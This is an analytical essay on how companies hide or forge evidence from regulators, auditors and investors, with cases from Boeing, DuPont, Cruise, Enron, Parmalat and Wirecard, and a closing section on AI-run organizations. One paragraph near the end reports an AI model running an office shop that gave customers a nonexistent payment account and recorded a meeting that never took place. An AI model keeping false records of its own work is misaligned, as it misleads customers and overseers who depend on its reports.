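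Doctors who knew there had been 74 trials could have been suspicious about the missing 23. Trial registration is meant to show doctors how many trials have been run. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, and the company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post its results online. Leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered at the start. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post results, generally within a year of completion.

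Publication has improved since. In 2022, Turner and other colleagues repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with three of 36 in the earlier analysis. Six of the 15 were unpublished, and two were published as positive. Public pressure on journals and companies may also have contributed to the improvement.

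Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that of 4,209 trials legally required to post results, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. Companies complied more often than universities. Registration also covers only trials on people, so it would not have revealed Pover's rat study or a company's surveys of its own users.

### Meta's research on young users

Facebook, now Meta, studied how its products affected teenagers even though no regulator required it to. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published findings from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one internal presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

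The company replied that the newspaper had picked out the worst results. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, girls who were struggling were more likely to report that Instagram helped than that it hurt, with body image the exception. Some of the research also involved only about 40 people. These are fair points, and surveys that ask people why they are unhappy are weak evidence of the cause. But outsiders could not have judged either side's selection of results without the leak.

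Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta, the company then canceled further work and attributed the result to negative media coverage, although some staff thought the findings were valid. One employee compared keeping quiet about them to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said that it stopped because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had quoted selectively.

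Meta's objection has some force, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and people who expect to feel better often say they do. But the result was consistent with public research. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) had found that four weeks without Facebook slightly improved people's well-being. As with Exxon, the company's knowledge of the finding was a more damaging secret than the finding itself.

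Several cases went to trial in 2026. On March 25 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). In July Meta appealed the Los Angeles jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August it agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended another trial and settled the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). In October it settled with a teenager in the middle of her trial (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

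### Do leaks and lawsuits discourage research?

A leak, like mandatory disclosure in the model, means that a company can no longer count on keeping a bad result quiet. One would therefore expect companies to do less of this research or to restrict access to it.

There is some evidence that Meta avoided doing research on its products' harms. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. According to these, the company's lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety in virtual reality, after the Haugen leak. Guidance to researchers suggested involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the work, and avoiding words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division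 since 2022. That figure doesn't show how many proposals Meta's lawyers narrowed or turned down, or how many researchers never proposed a study.

Evidence about AI companies is thinner and points both ways. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that researchers had left OpenAI because they thought it had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. The alleged motive was to protect the company's image rather than to avoid a leak or a lawsuit. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The parents of a teenager who had killed himself were already suing the company. A lawsuit can evidently push a company to publish, perhaps to show that it is dealing with the problem.

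Nobody can measure the overall effect, because companies don't register studies of their users the way they register drug trials. The European Union has tried to address this by requiring the largest online platforms to assess their own risks every year, including risks to children. Since October 2025, approved outside researchers have also been able to request the platforms' internal data, so a platform that decides not to study a harm now risks having others study it.

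## What happens when a company withholds a known hazard from its regulator?

A safety regulator can usually demand an answer when a company is silent, whereas shareholders can only guess the reason. The regulator can make test results a condition of approval, order the company to hand over documents, and seek penalties for omissions. Hiding a hazard from a safety agency can also be a crime, although silence towards shareholders is often lawful.

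These powers are less useful when the regulator doesn't know what to ask. The company designs the product, runs or pays for most of the tests and writes up the results. Skepticism is also hard to apply, because an official who receives 100 studies has no particular reason to suspect a 101st. And many regulatory decisions are all-or-nothing, so the company can lose an approval over one unfavorable fact.

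### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of its 737. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in a "high-speed, wind-up turn", a sharp corkscrew maneuver that test pilots fly but passengers should never experience. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down.

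One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training 737 pilots needed to fly it. "Level B" training took a few hours on a computer or tablet, while "Level D" generally required a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, because cheap training made the plane easier to sell to airlines that already flew the 737.

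In a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that it told the FAA's airworthiness staff, but not the training group, about a change to MCAS. In June 2015 its staff had told the training group, correctly at the time, that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covered almost all flight, including around takeoff and landing. Without this information, the training group provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

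Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX was responsible for keeping the training group informed. He discovered the change on November 15, 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator, and told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Until then he had made an honest mistake, which he could have corrected with one email. Instead, a week later, he asked the group to delete MCAS from its training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January. The group agreed, and its July 2017 report required only Level B training. US airlines' pilot manuals did not mention MCAS.

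On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The training group learned about the wider speed range only after this crash. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, and the US grounded the plane three days later. The FAA therefore knew the full range for months before the second crash and still let the plane fly, so telling a regulator about a hazard doesn't guarantee that it will act in time.

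### Company employees who check for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" check designs and tests on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. They know the plane better than outsiders do and can spot a problem early, but reporting it may annoy the managers who control their careers.

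According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation among the committee's main criticisms.

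Delegation explains only part of the failure, because the FAA's own staff made the training decision, using an outdated description of MCAS. In December 2020 Congress addressed both problems by tightening the FAA's supervision of authorized representatives and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

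### Five years of the Boeing case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if it complied with the terms of an agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of this compensated airlines for lost business, and $243.6 million, less than 10%, was a criminal penalty (Michigan Public, 2021). The agreement did not protect individual employees. Prosecutors charged the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never properly told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat.

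In January 2024, days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May, the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) replaced it. Boeing again admitted the facts and agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty, pay the victims' families $444.5 million, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal,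 2026). The Fifth Circuit appeals court (2026) rejected the families' challenge in March and in May refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Boeing has therefore admitted to defrauding its regulator, but no court has convicted the company or any of its employees over MCAS.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

Unlike aircraft, which need approval before they can fly, many older chemicals were on sale before any US agency reviewed them. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 therefore relies on manufacturers to report hazards. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As with materiality, the company first decides privately whether its information meets the standard for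 disclosure.

PFAS are a family of thousands of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. 3M made one of them, PFOA, and DuPont used it to produce Teflon. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) analyzed 39 internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006, which the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont.

In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses. A 1970 memo described PFOA as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 two dogs died after each swallowed one dose of a closely related compound. The companies then asked female workers about their pregnancies. Two of eight babies born to DuPont workers had birth defects affecting their eyes, and a third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont moved women away from PFOA in 1981, but told employees it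 knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects there.

The early findings predate the reporting law, and two cases among eight births could be due to chance. Withholding the cord blood result is harder to excuse, because it showed that the chemical could pass from a worker to her baby. In 1980 3M's medical director did publish a study showing that workers had raised levels of such chemicals in their blood, though he concluded that this had not made them ill. A plaintiff's lawyer collected the documents, so they may leave out some of the companies' better conduct. Gaber and her co-authors accept that the collection is small but conclude that these companies relied more on silence than on spreading doubt.

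The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004, using evidence from Bilott's lawsuit. DuPont settled the next year without admitting liability, agreeing to a $10.25 million penalty and about $6.2 million of environmental projects. The penalty was the largest civil penalty the agency had then obtained under any environmental law, but the whole settlement equaled about six days of DuPont's $1 billion annual revenue from PFOA products. 3M paid about $1.5 million in 2006 over violations it had reported after auditing itself.

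Small penalties do little to deter concealment when discovery is unlikely. If hiding a hazard earns a company $100 million and regulators discover one concealment in five, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make hiding unprofitable on average. Private lawsuits over PFOA came closer to a penalty large enough to deter concealment. By 2017 more than 3,500 people had won settlements totaling $670.7 million over illnesses they linked to the chemical, roughly 40 times what DuPont paid in the EPA settlement.

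### Comparing two regulators' files

We can't tell from the Boeing and DuPont cases, or from the known cases of buried research, how often companies hide information. Mie and Rudén (2023) came closer to measuring this in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*. After finding one missing study of a form of the weedkiller glyphosate, they checked systematically for others.

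To test whether a pesticide harms the developing brain, researchers dose pregnant rats and then examine their offspring's brains and behavior. EU law doesn't require such a study for every pesticide, but a company that has done one must include it in its application or justify leaving it out. Mie and Rudén identified 35 studies that companies had given to the EPA and looked for each in the latest EU application for the same substance. Nine (26%) were missing, all without justification. Bayer and Syngenta had each sponsored three of the nine.

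Three of the nine missing studies have affected regulation, and Mie and Rudén think another four could. Syngenta, for example, had tested the insecticide abamectin in 2005 and again in 2007. Austria, which was reviewing it for the EU, requested the results between 2016 and 2018. Regulators used them to lower the amount they considered safe to consume, which meant restricting some uses, such as on apples.

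Some of the studies in the 26% may have been missing because one company failed to tell another, since the company applying for renewal was not always the one that had sponsored the study. The 26% also includes a study of the insecticide ethoprophos that European reviewers had already assessed in 2005. It was missing only from a later application by AMVAC, which had bought the product from Bayer.

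In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer replies that it always followed the rules, that some studies finished only after it had applied, and that none of the studies could have changed the assessment. Syngenta also rejected the conclusions, according to *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023). Bayer's last claim is correct for fenamiphos, where the study made no difference once regulators had read it, but not for ethoprophos. US reviewers had found that ethoprophos had behavioral effects at every dose, and EU regulators later adopted this view and cited it among their reasons for not renewing approval.

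Letting companies judge which studies matter creates a more general problem, because regulators may interpret the same results differently. In six cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest doses that the laboratory and the regulators considered harmless to the offspring. The regulators set a lower dose in four of them. In a fifth, they chose the same dose but identified a more serious effect above it.

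### Registering studies before they start

Since March 2021, Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of any study they commission to support an application, by the time the study begins. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must separately report the same study, so a company can't hide a study done there unless the laboratory also breaks the law.

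EFSA treats an application as inadmissible if it omits a registered study without a valid reason. The company can reapply with the study included, but the authority waits six months before starting to assess whether the new application is valid. The same delay applies if the company submits a study it never registered. Drug trial registers work similarly, except that EFSA publishes study details only after it has received an application and decided what to disclose.

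The rule has gaps. Laboratories outside the EU must report only if an agreement with their country requires it. A company might also argue that it did a study for American regulators and not to support a European application, and several of the missing studies did begin that way. Most importantly, the rule doesn't cover older studies. Of the 318 conventional pesticide substances approved in the EU in early 2023, only four had won their first approval in the previous five years, so regulators will rely mainly on unregistered studies for a long time.

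Mie and Rudén propose having inspectors collect laboratories' lists of past studies and compare them with companies' applications. This could reveal studies that no regulator has seen. The European Commission has proposed making most approvals indefinite, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. This would end routine renewals, even though Mie and Rudén and the regulators found these gaps by examining renewal applications.

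### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

Cruise met officials the next day. Its staff tried to show them a video of the whole accident but did not tell them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

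Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its January 2024 report found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles. Managers had been preoccupied with correcting news coverage that blamed their car for the original collision. They planned to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm blamed bad leadership, poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them.

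That finding deserves some caution, since the companies under investigation paid for it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these penalties did. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the loss, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

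### What exposed them, and how long it took

| Case | When the company knew | What exposed the omission | Time until the regulator learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | November 2016 | A fatal crash | About two years |
| DuPont | 1981 (cord blood result) | Documents from a lawsuit | About 20 years |
| Pesticides | 2001–2007 | Comparison with US files | 11–21 years, leaving out ethoprophos |
| Cruise | October 2023 | Another agency and a video | 11 days |

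How long a withheld hazard stays hidden depends a lot on the type of harm. Investigators examine every airliner crash and recover the flight data, and a driverless car records its own accidents. A chemical that slightly raises the risk of a common cancer leaves no such record, because no doctor can tell which patients would have been healthy without it. Nobody would have had a reason to search DuPont's files if a farmer whose cattle were dying had not hired the lawyer Robert Bilott.

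The table includes only concealments that were discovered. The true average delay must be longer than these cases suggest, since a company that began hiding a hazard in 2015 and is still hiding it can't appear yet.

Even the pesticide comparison can't detect a study that a company hid from both regulators. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times, and the same method can estimate how many studies exist. Suppose EU files held 30 studies of this kind, including the 26 that Mie and Rudén found in both places. US regulators would then have 26 of the 30, or 87%. If their 35 studies were also 87% of all that exist, the total would be about 40. The two sets of files would contain 39 different studies between them, leaving about one that neither regulator had seen. But this method assumes that hiding a study from one regulator makes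 a company no more likely to hide it from the other. A company with a very alarming result would probably hide it from both, so the estimate would be too low.

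## What if the evidence itself is forged?

A company that forges evidence can produce it when somebody asks, whereas one that leaves a study out of its regulator's file has to hope that nobody asks for it. The unraveling argument excludes forgery by assuming that outsiders would catch a false document, but Enron, Parmalat and Wirecard each got a false picture of their finances past their auditors for years.

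### Enron's genuine documents

Enron, an energy trader, misled investors largely with genuine paperwork. It used mark-to-market accounting, which let it record the expected profit from a long contract as soon as it signed. Where such contracts trade actively, the market price limits how much profit a company can claim, but Enron valued many of its longest contracts with its own models. In 2000 it agreed with Blockbuster, a video rental chain, to deliver films over the internet for 20 years. Within a year it had recorded about $111 million of profit from a service that was barely past the trial stage. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could check the contract and the arithmetic, but no outside record could show how many people would order films over the next 20 years.

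Enron also moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. The rules of the time allowed this if an independent investor put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. In 1997 a partnership called Chewco bought a $383 million stake in an Enron venture, so outsiders had to risk about $11.5 million. Barclays supplied almost all of this, but a side agreement secured $6.6 million of the bank's money with cash from the Enron venture. Chewco therefore failed the 3% requirement from the start. Andersen later said that Enron had never shown it the side agreement.

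*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in September 2000 how much of the energy traders' profit came from their own estimates. Enron treated doubters badly. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, insulted a fund manager who complained on a conference call that the company had not published a balance sheet with its earnings. After Enron complained about an Andersen partner who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off the job. When Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman about the partnerships in August 2001, the company took legal advice on firing her.

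The check on Chewco came closer than any other to ending Enron, though no single check did. In early November 2001, with the SEC already investigating, Andersen saw the side agreement. Enron then added Chewco and related partnerships to its accounts, which cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million. The company filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

### Parmalat's bank letter

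Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, forged a bank confirmation. Its accounts for 2002 showed about €3.95 billion at Bank of America, in the name of a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat. Grant Thornton audited Bonlat, and Deloitte, the group's main auditor, relied on that work. Grant Thornton wrote to the bank asking it to confirm the balance, but the letter reportedly went out through Parmalat's mail. The reply came on Bank of America letterhead and confirmed the balance. Somebody at Parmalat had made it with a scanner and passed it through a fax machine so that it looked authentic.

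Analysts at Merrill Lynch had advised clients to sell Parmalat's shares in December 2002, partly because they couldn't see why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Parmalat said it wanted the money ready for acquisitions, and investors went on buying its bonds. A year later it struggled to repay a €150 million bond, even though it said it had billions in the bank. Bank of America then said that the account did not exist and that the letter was false. Parmalat announced this on December 19, 2003, and was insolvent within days, with debts of about €14 billion.

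### Wirecard's trustees

Wirecard, a German payments company, said that partner companies in Asia processed payments for it and that trustees held the proceeds, which supposedly reached €1.9 billion, in bank accounts. For several years its auditor, EY, reportedly accepted a Singapore trustee's confirmations of the balances without asking the bank. In 2025 a Singapore court jailed a director of the trustee firm over false letters about the balances.

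German shareholder activists questioned Wirecard's accounts as early as 2008, though some of them had undisclosed bets against the shares. The *Financial Times* began publishing its doubts in 2015. In 2018 Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, started an internal inquiry into suspected forgery, and Wirecard forced him out. After the newspaper reported the allegations in early 2019, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. Investors could reasonably take this as official support for the company.

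KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to answer its critics, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the Asian business. EY now insisted on hearing from the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the €1.9 billion, and both said the documents were false. Wirecard collapsed that June after admitting that the money did not exist, as eNCA's *Huge Wirecard fraud trial opens in Germany* recounts.

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022. He denies wrongdoing and, according to Insurance Journal, accuses others of running a shadow operation without his knowledge. The court can't question his second-in-command, Jan Marsalek, who fled to Russia (The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026)). In September 2026 the judges said Braun's claim to be a victim was baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*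 (2026). They plan to give their verdict on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings (LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026)).

EY suffered less than Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

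### How a bank confirmation works

To confirm a bank balance, an auditor chooses an account, identifies somebody at the bank who knows about it, writes to that person and waits for a written reply. The request may state the balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form gives better evidence because the recipient has to look up the figure to complete it, but fewer recipients reply.

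A dishonest company can interfere when an auditor writes to its bank. It can supply a false address for the bank, offer to post the auditor's letter, collect the reply and replace it, or bribe whoever answers. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the US futures broker Peregrine Financial, used a false address for nearly 20 years. He rented a post office box, gave it as the bank's address, and filled in the forms that arrived there. His scheme ended in 2012, when the industry's regulator began checking balances with banks electronically. About $200 million of customers' money was missing.

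The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to regulate auditors, has since tightened the US rules. Its *AS 2310* (2023) applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must now verify cash held by a third party by either getting a confirmation from the holder or looking directly at the holder's records, for example on a bank's secure website. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*, most auditors already confirmed cash, so the standard's provisions on interception may matter more.

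Under the new standard, the auditor has to send the request and receive the reply without the company's help. If the reply goes to the company, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. An oral answer doesn't count. The auditor should be suspicious of a reply that comes from an unexpected address, lacks a signature or omits the original request. Many confirmations now go through an electronic intermediary, and the auditor can't use one whose controls the company can override.

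These rules would have exposed Parmalat's letter if Grant Thornton had followed them. Wirecard is a harder case, because a trustee can look like a knowledgeable outsider. Under the standard, auditors should consider whether the person confirming a balance is biased, but an auditor who has no reason to suspect the trustee might still write to him instead of the bank. Auditors should also consider confirming the terms of risky, complex transactions, including any side agreements, but they don't have to do it. A letter asking Barclays to confirm those terms might have exposed Chewco four years earlier.

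### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Outsiders or employees exposed 152 of them, and the companies revealed the rest, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers about 15%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed only about 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists' share rises to almost a quarter when bigger frauds count for more.

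Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern to who has the information and who gains from revealing it. Employees often come across fraud at work, but among those who reported it and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. Someone who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere.

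Auditors have the access needed to detect fraud but little incentive to expose it. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. The share of frauds detected by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. However, the audit firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, which would have frightened auditors into looking harder even without the new standard.

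The study can't show who is best at finding fraud overall, because it covers only frauds that somebody found. It may also understate employees' role, since some journalists and short sellers probably had a secret source inside the company.

### How much goes undetected

The same researchers used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. About a fifth of large US companies used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After Enron, they all had to find a new one, while journalists and short sellers searched them for another scandal. The estimate assumes that these companies were as likely to commit fraud as any others, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. For example, if investigators caught 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies, then only one in three frauds would normally be detected.

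Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, applied this reasoning to misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their totals and detection rates imply the following counts:

| Type of misconduct | Caught among 353 former Andersen clients | Caught among 2,404 other companies | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 | 14 | 29% |
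| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 | 46 | 52% |

They think the extra scrutiny was most thorough for the first two types, which together give a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The next step is a division:

Share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught / share of frauds caught

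In an average year, about 3.3% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later caught. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are caught, gives 10% of large companies committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%.

The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no worse than others, holds up fairly well. They had more debt and included more utilities, but before 2001 they looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. The groups also did not differ significantly in 2004–2006. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, we would expect fewer among former Andersen clients in those years.

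The second assumption, that scrutiny exposed everything, is surely false. This makes the estimate too low, which is why Dyck and colleagues call it a lower bound. But some of the extra misconduct may reflect stricter judgment, which would push the estimate up. A new auditor has good reason to blame its predecessor, so it may have demanded corrections to borderline accounting that another auditor would have accepted.

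The counts are also small. If auditors had exposed five frauds among former Andersen clients instead of seven, the first detection rate would have been 41%. The 10% figure comes from applying the detection rate for accounting misconduct to all securities fraud. Using the 47% rate for securities fraud would give about 7%.

The study also counts settled allegations as fraud, and many of its cases involve no false document. It includes the auction house Sotheby's, for example, because the company did not tell shareholders that it was fixing prices. The study is still good evidence that most frauds go undetected, but it doesn't show that one in ten large companies forges its accounts.

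### Collateral that several lenders think they own

Two US bankruptcies in September 2025 involved claims that can mislead even when a third party confirms them. Suppose a company borrows $8 million from each of three lenders, using the same $10 million invoice as security. If a lender asks the customer whether the invoice is genuine, the customer will truthfully say yes, but the lender won't learn about the other two loans.

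Prosecutors say Tricolor, a used-car dealer and lender in Texas, pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only about $1.4 billion. Its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty in June 2026 (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). First Brands, a maker of car parts, failed the same month as Tricolor. Prosecutors allege that its founder, Patrick James, obtained billions of dollars in loans by deception between 2018 and 2025 (Parlato, *Who Really Killed First Brands?*, 2026). The alleged methods include inflating invoices and pledging the same collateral more than once. James denies wrongdoing. The company owed $11 billion, and two executives have confessed (Parlato, *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5*, 2026).

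Forgers can also use email to fake confirmations, as Wasendorf did with his post office box. In August 2025 lenders led by HPS, an investment firm owned by BlackRock, sued the telecoms businessman Bankim Brahmbhatt over loans of more than $500 million. They allege that the emails confirming his companies' invoices came from fictitious customers, using web addresses that resembled those of real telecoms companies. His lawyer disputes the allegations.

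AI makes convincing fake documents easier to produce. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. These are small frauds by employees, and AppZen profits from concern about them. But the same tools can produce bank statements, invoices and hundreds of consistent emails to go with them. Parmalat needed only a scanner to forge its letter, and auditors who judge documents by their appearance will now catch even fewer fakes. An auditor who contacts the bank independently relies much less on what the document looks like.

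### What a forged report does to suspicion

Suppose 100 firms are worth $50 million each and another 100 are worth $10 million each. If only the strong firms can prove their value, investors pay $50 million for a firm with proof and $10 million for a silent one. If ten of the weak firms forge the proof, investors who know this but can't tell which firms did it will pay the average value of the 110 firms that show proof, about $46 million. Each forger gains about $36 million, and each strong firm loses almost $4 million. Investors still price the silent firms correctly, but their skepticism about silence doesn't stop them from overpaying for the forgers. If every weak firm forged the proof, investors would learn nothing from it, all 200 firms would sell for $30 million, and each forger would gain only $20 million.

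A forged document lets a company avoid the suspicion that silence would raise, and it can also reduce the suspicion investors already had. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's cash is fictitious. If honest companies always produce a bank letter, a company that refuses to will look almost certainly guilty. If the company does produce a letter, and the investor thinks half of dishonest companies could forge one, the estimate should fall from 20% to 11%. If the investor thinks only 1% could, it should fall to about 0.25%, and the investor will probably stop asking questions.

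The Merrill Lynch analysts had noticed that Parmalat borrowed as if it had no cash, which the bank letter could not explain. Such evidence is harder to forge because it comes from a company's dealings with banks, customers and suppliers who keep their own records. But it is also easier to explain away, especially when the company can point to an audited balance.

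## Would organizations run by AI leave outsiders an informative picture?

Parmalat's bank could contradict the forged letter because it kept its own records. In an organization run by AI, AI systems would make most of the decisions and also write the records, public reports and answers to auditors. If banks, customers and suppliers used similar systems to keep their records, outsiders might have fewer independent records to compare.

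No listed company is run by AI yet. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, and a human chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts. But AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, already do some of the work. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to trade for them (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). According to *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), hospitals increasingly use agents to write persuasive insurance claims, and insurers use AI to screen them.

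A small early trial produced false records that nobody had intended. *Project Vend* describes how the AI developer Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its office in 2025. The model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how often a current one would make such mistakes.

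Predictions about a company run entirely by AI are inferences from disclosure theory and from experiments with AI agents. They can be grouped by the theory's assumptions, most of which AI could make either more or less accurate.

### Logs and the excuse of ignorance

Unraveling requires outsiders to know that a firm has the information. A human manager can plausibly claim never to have seen a complaint about a burning heater, but that would be harder for a company whose software reads and logs every complaint.

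In the earlier endowment example, if there is a 25% chance that a firm is uninformed, informed firms worth up to $33 million can hide their value. If complete logs cut that chance to 0.1%, only firms worth less than about $3 million could do so.

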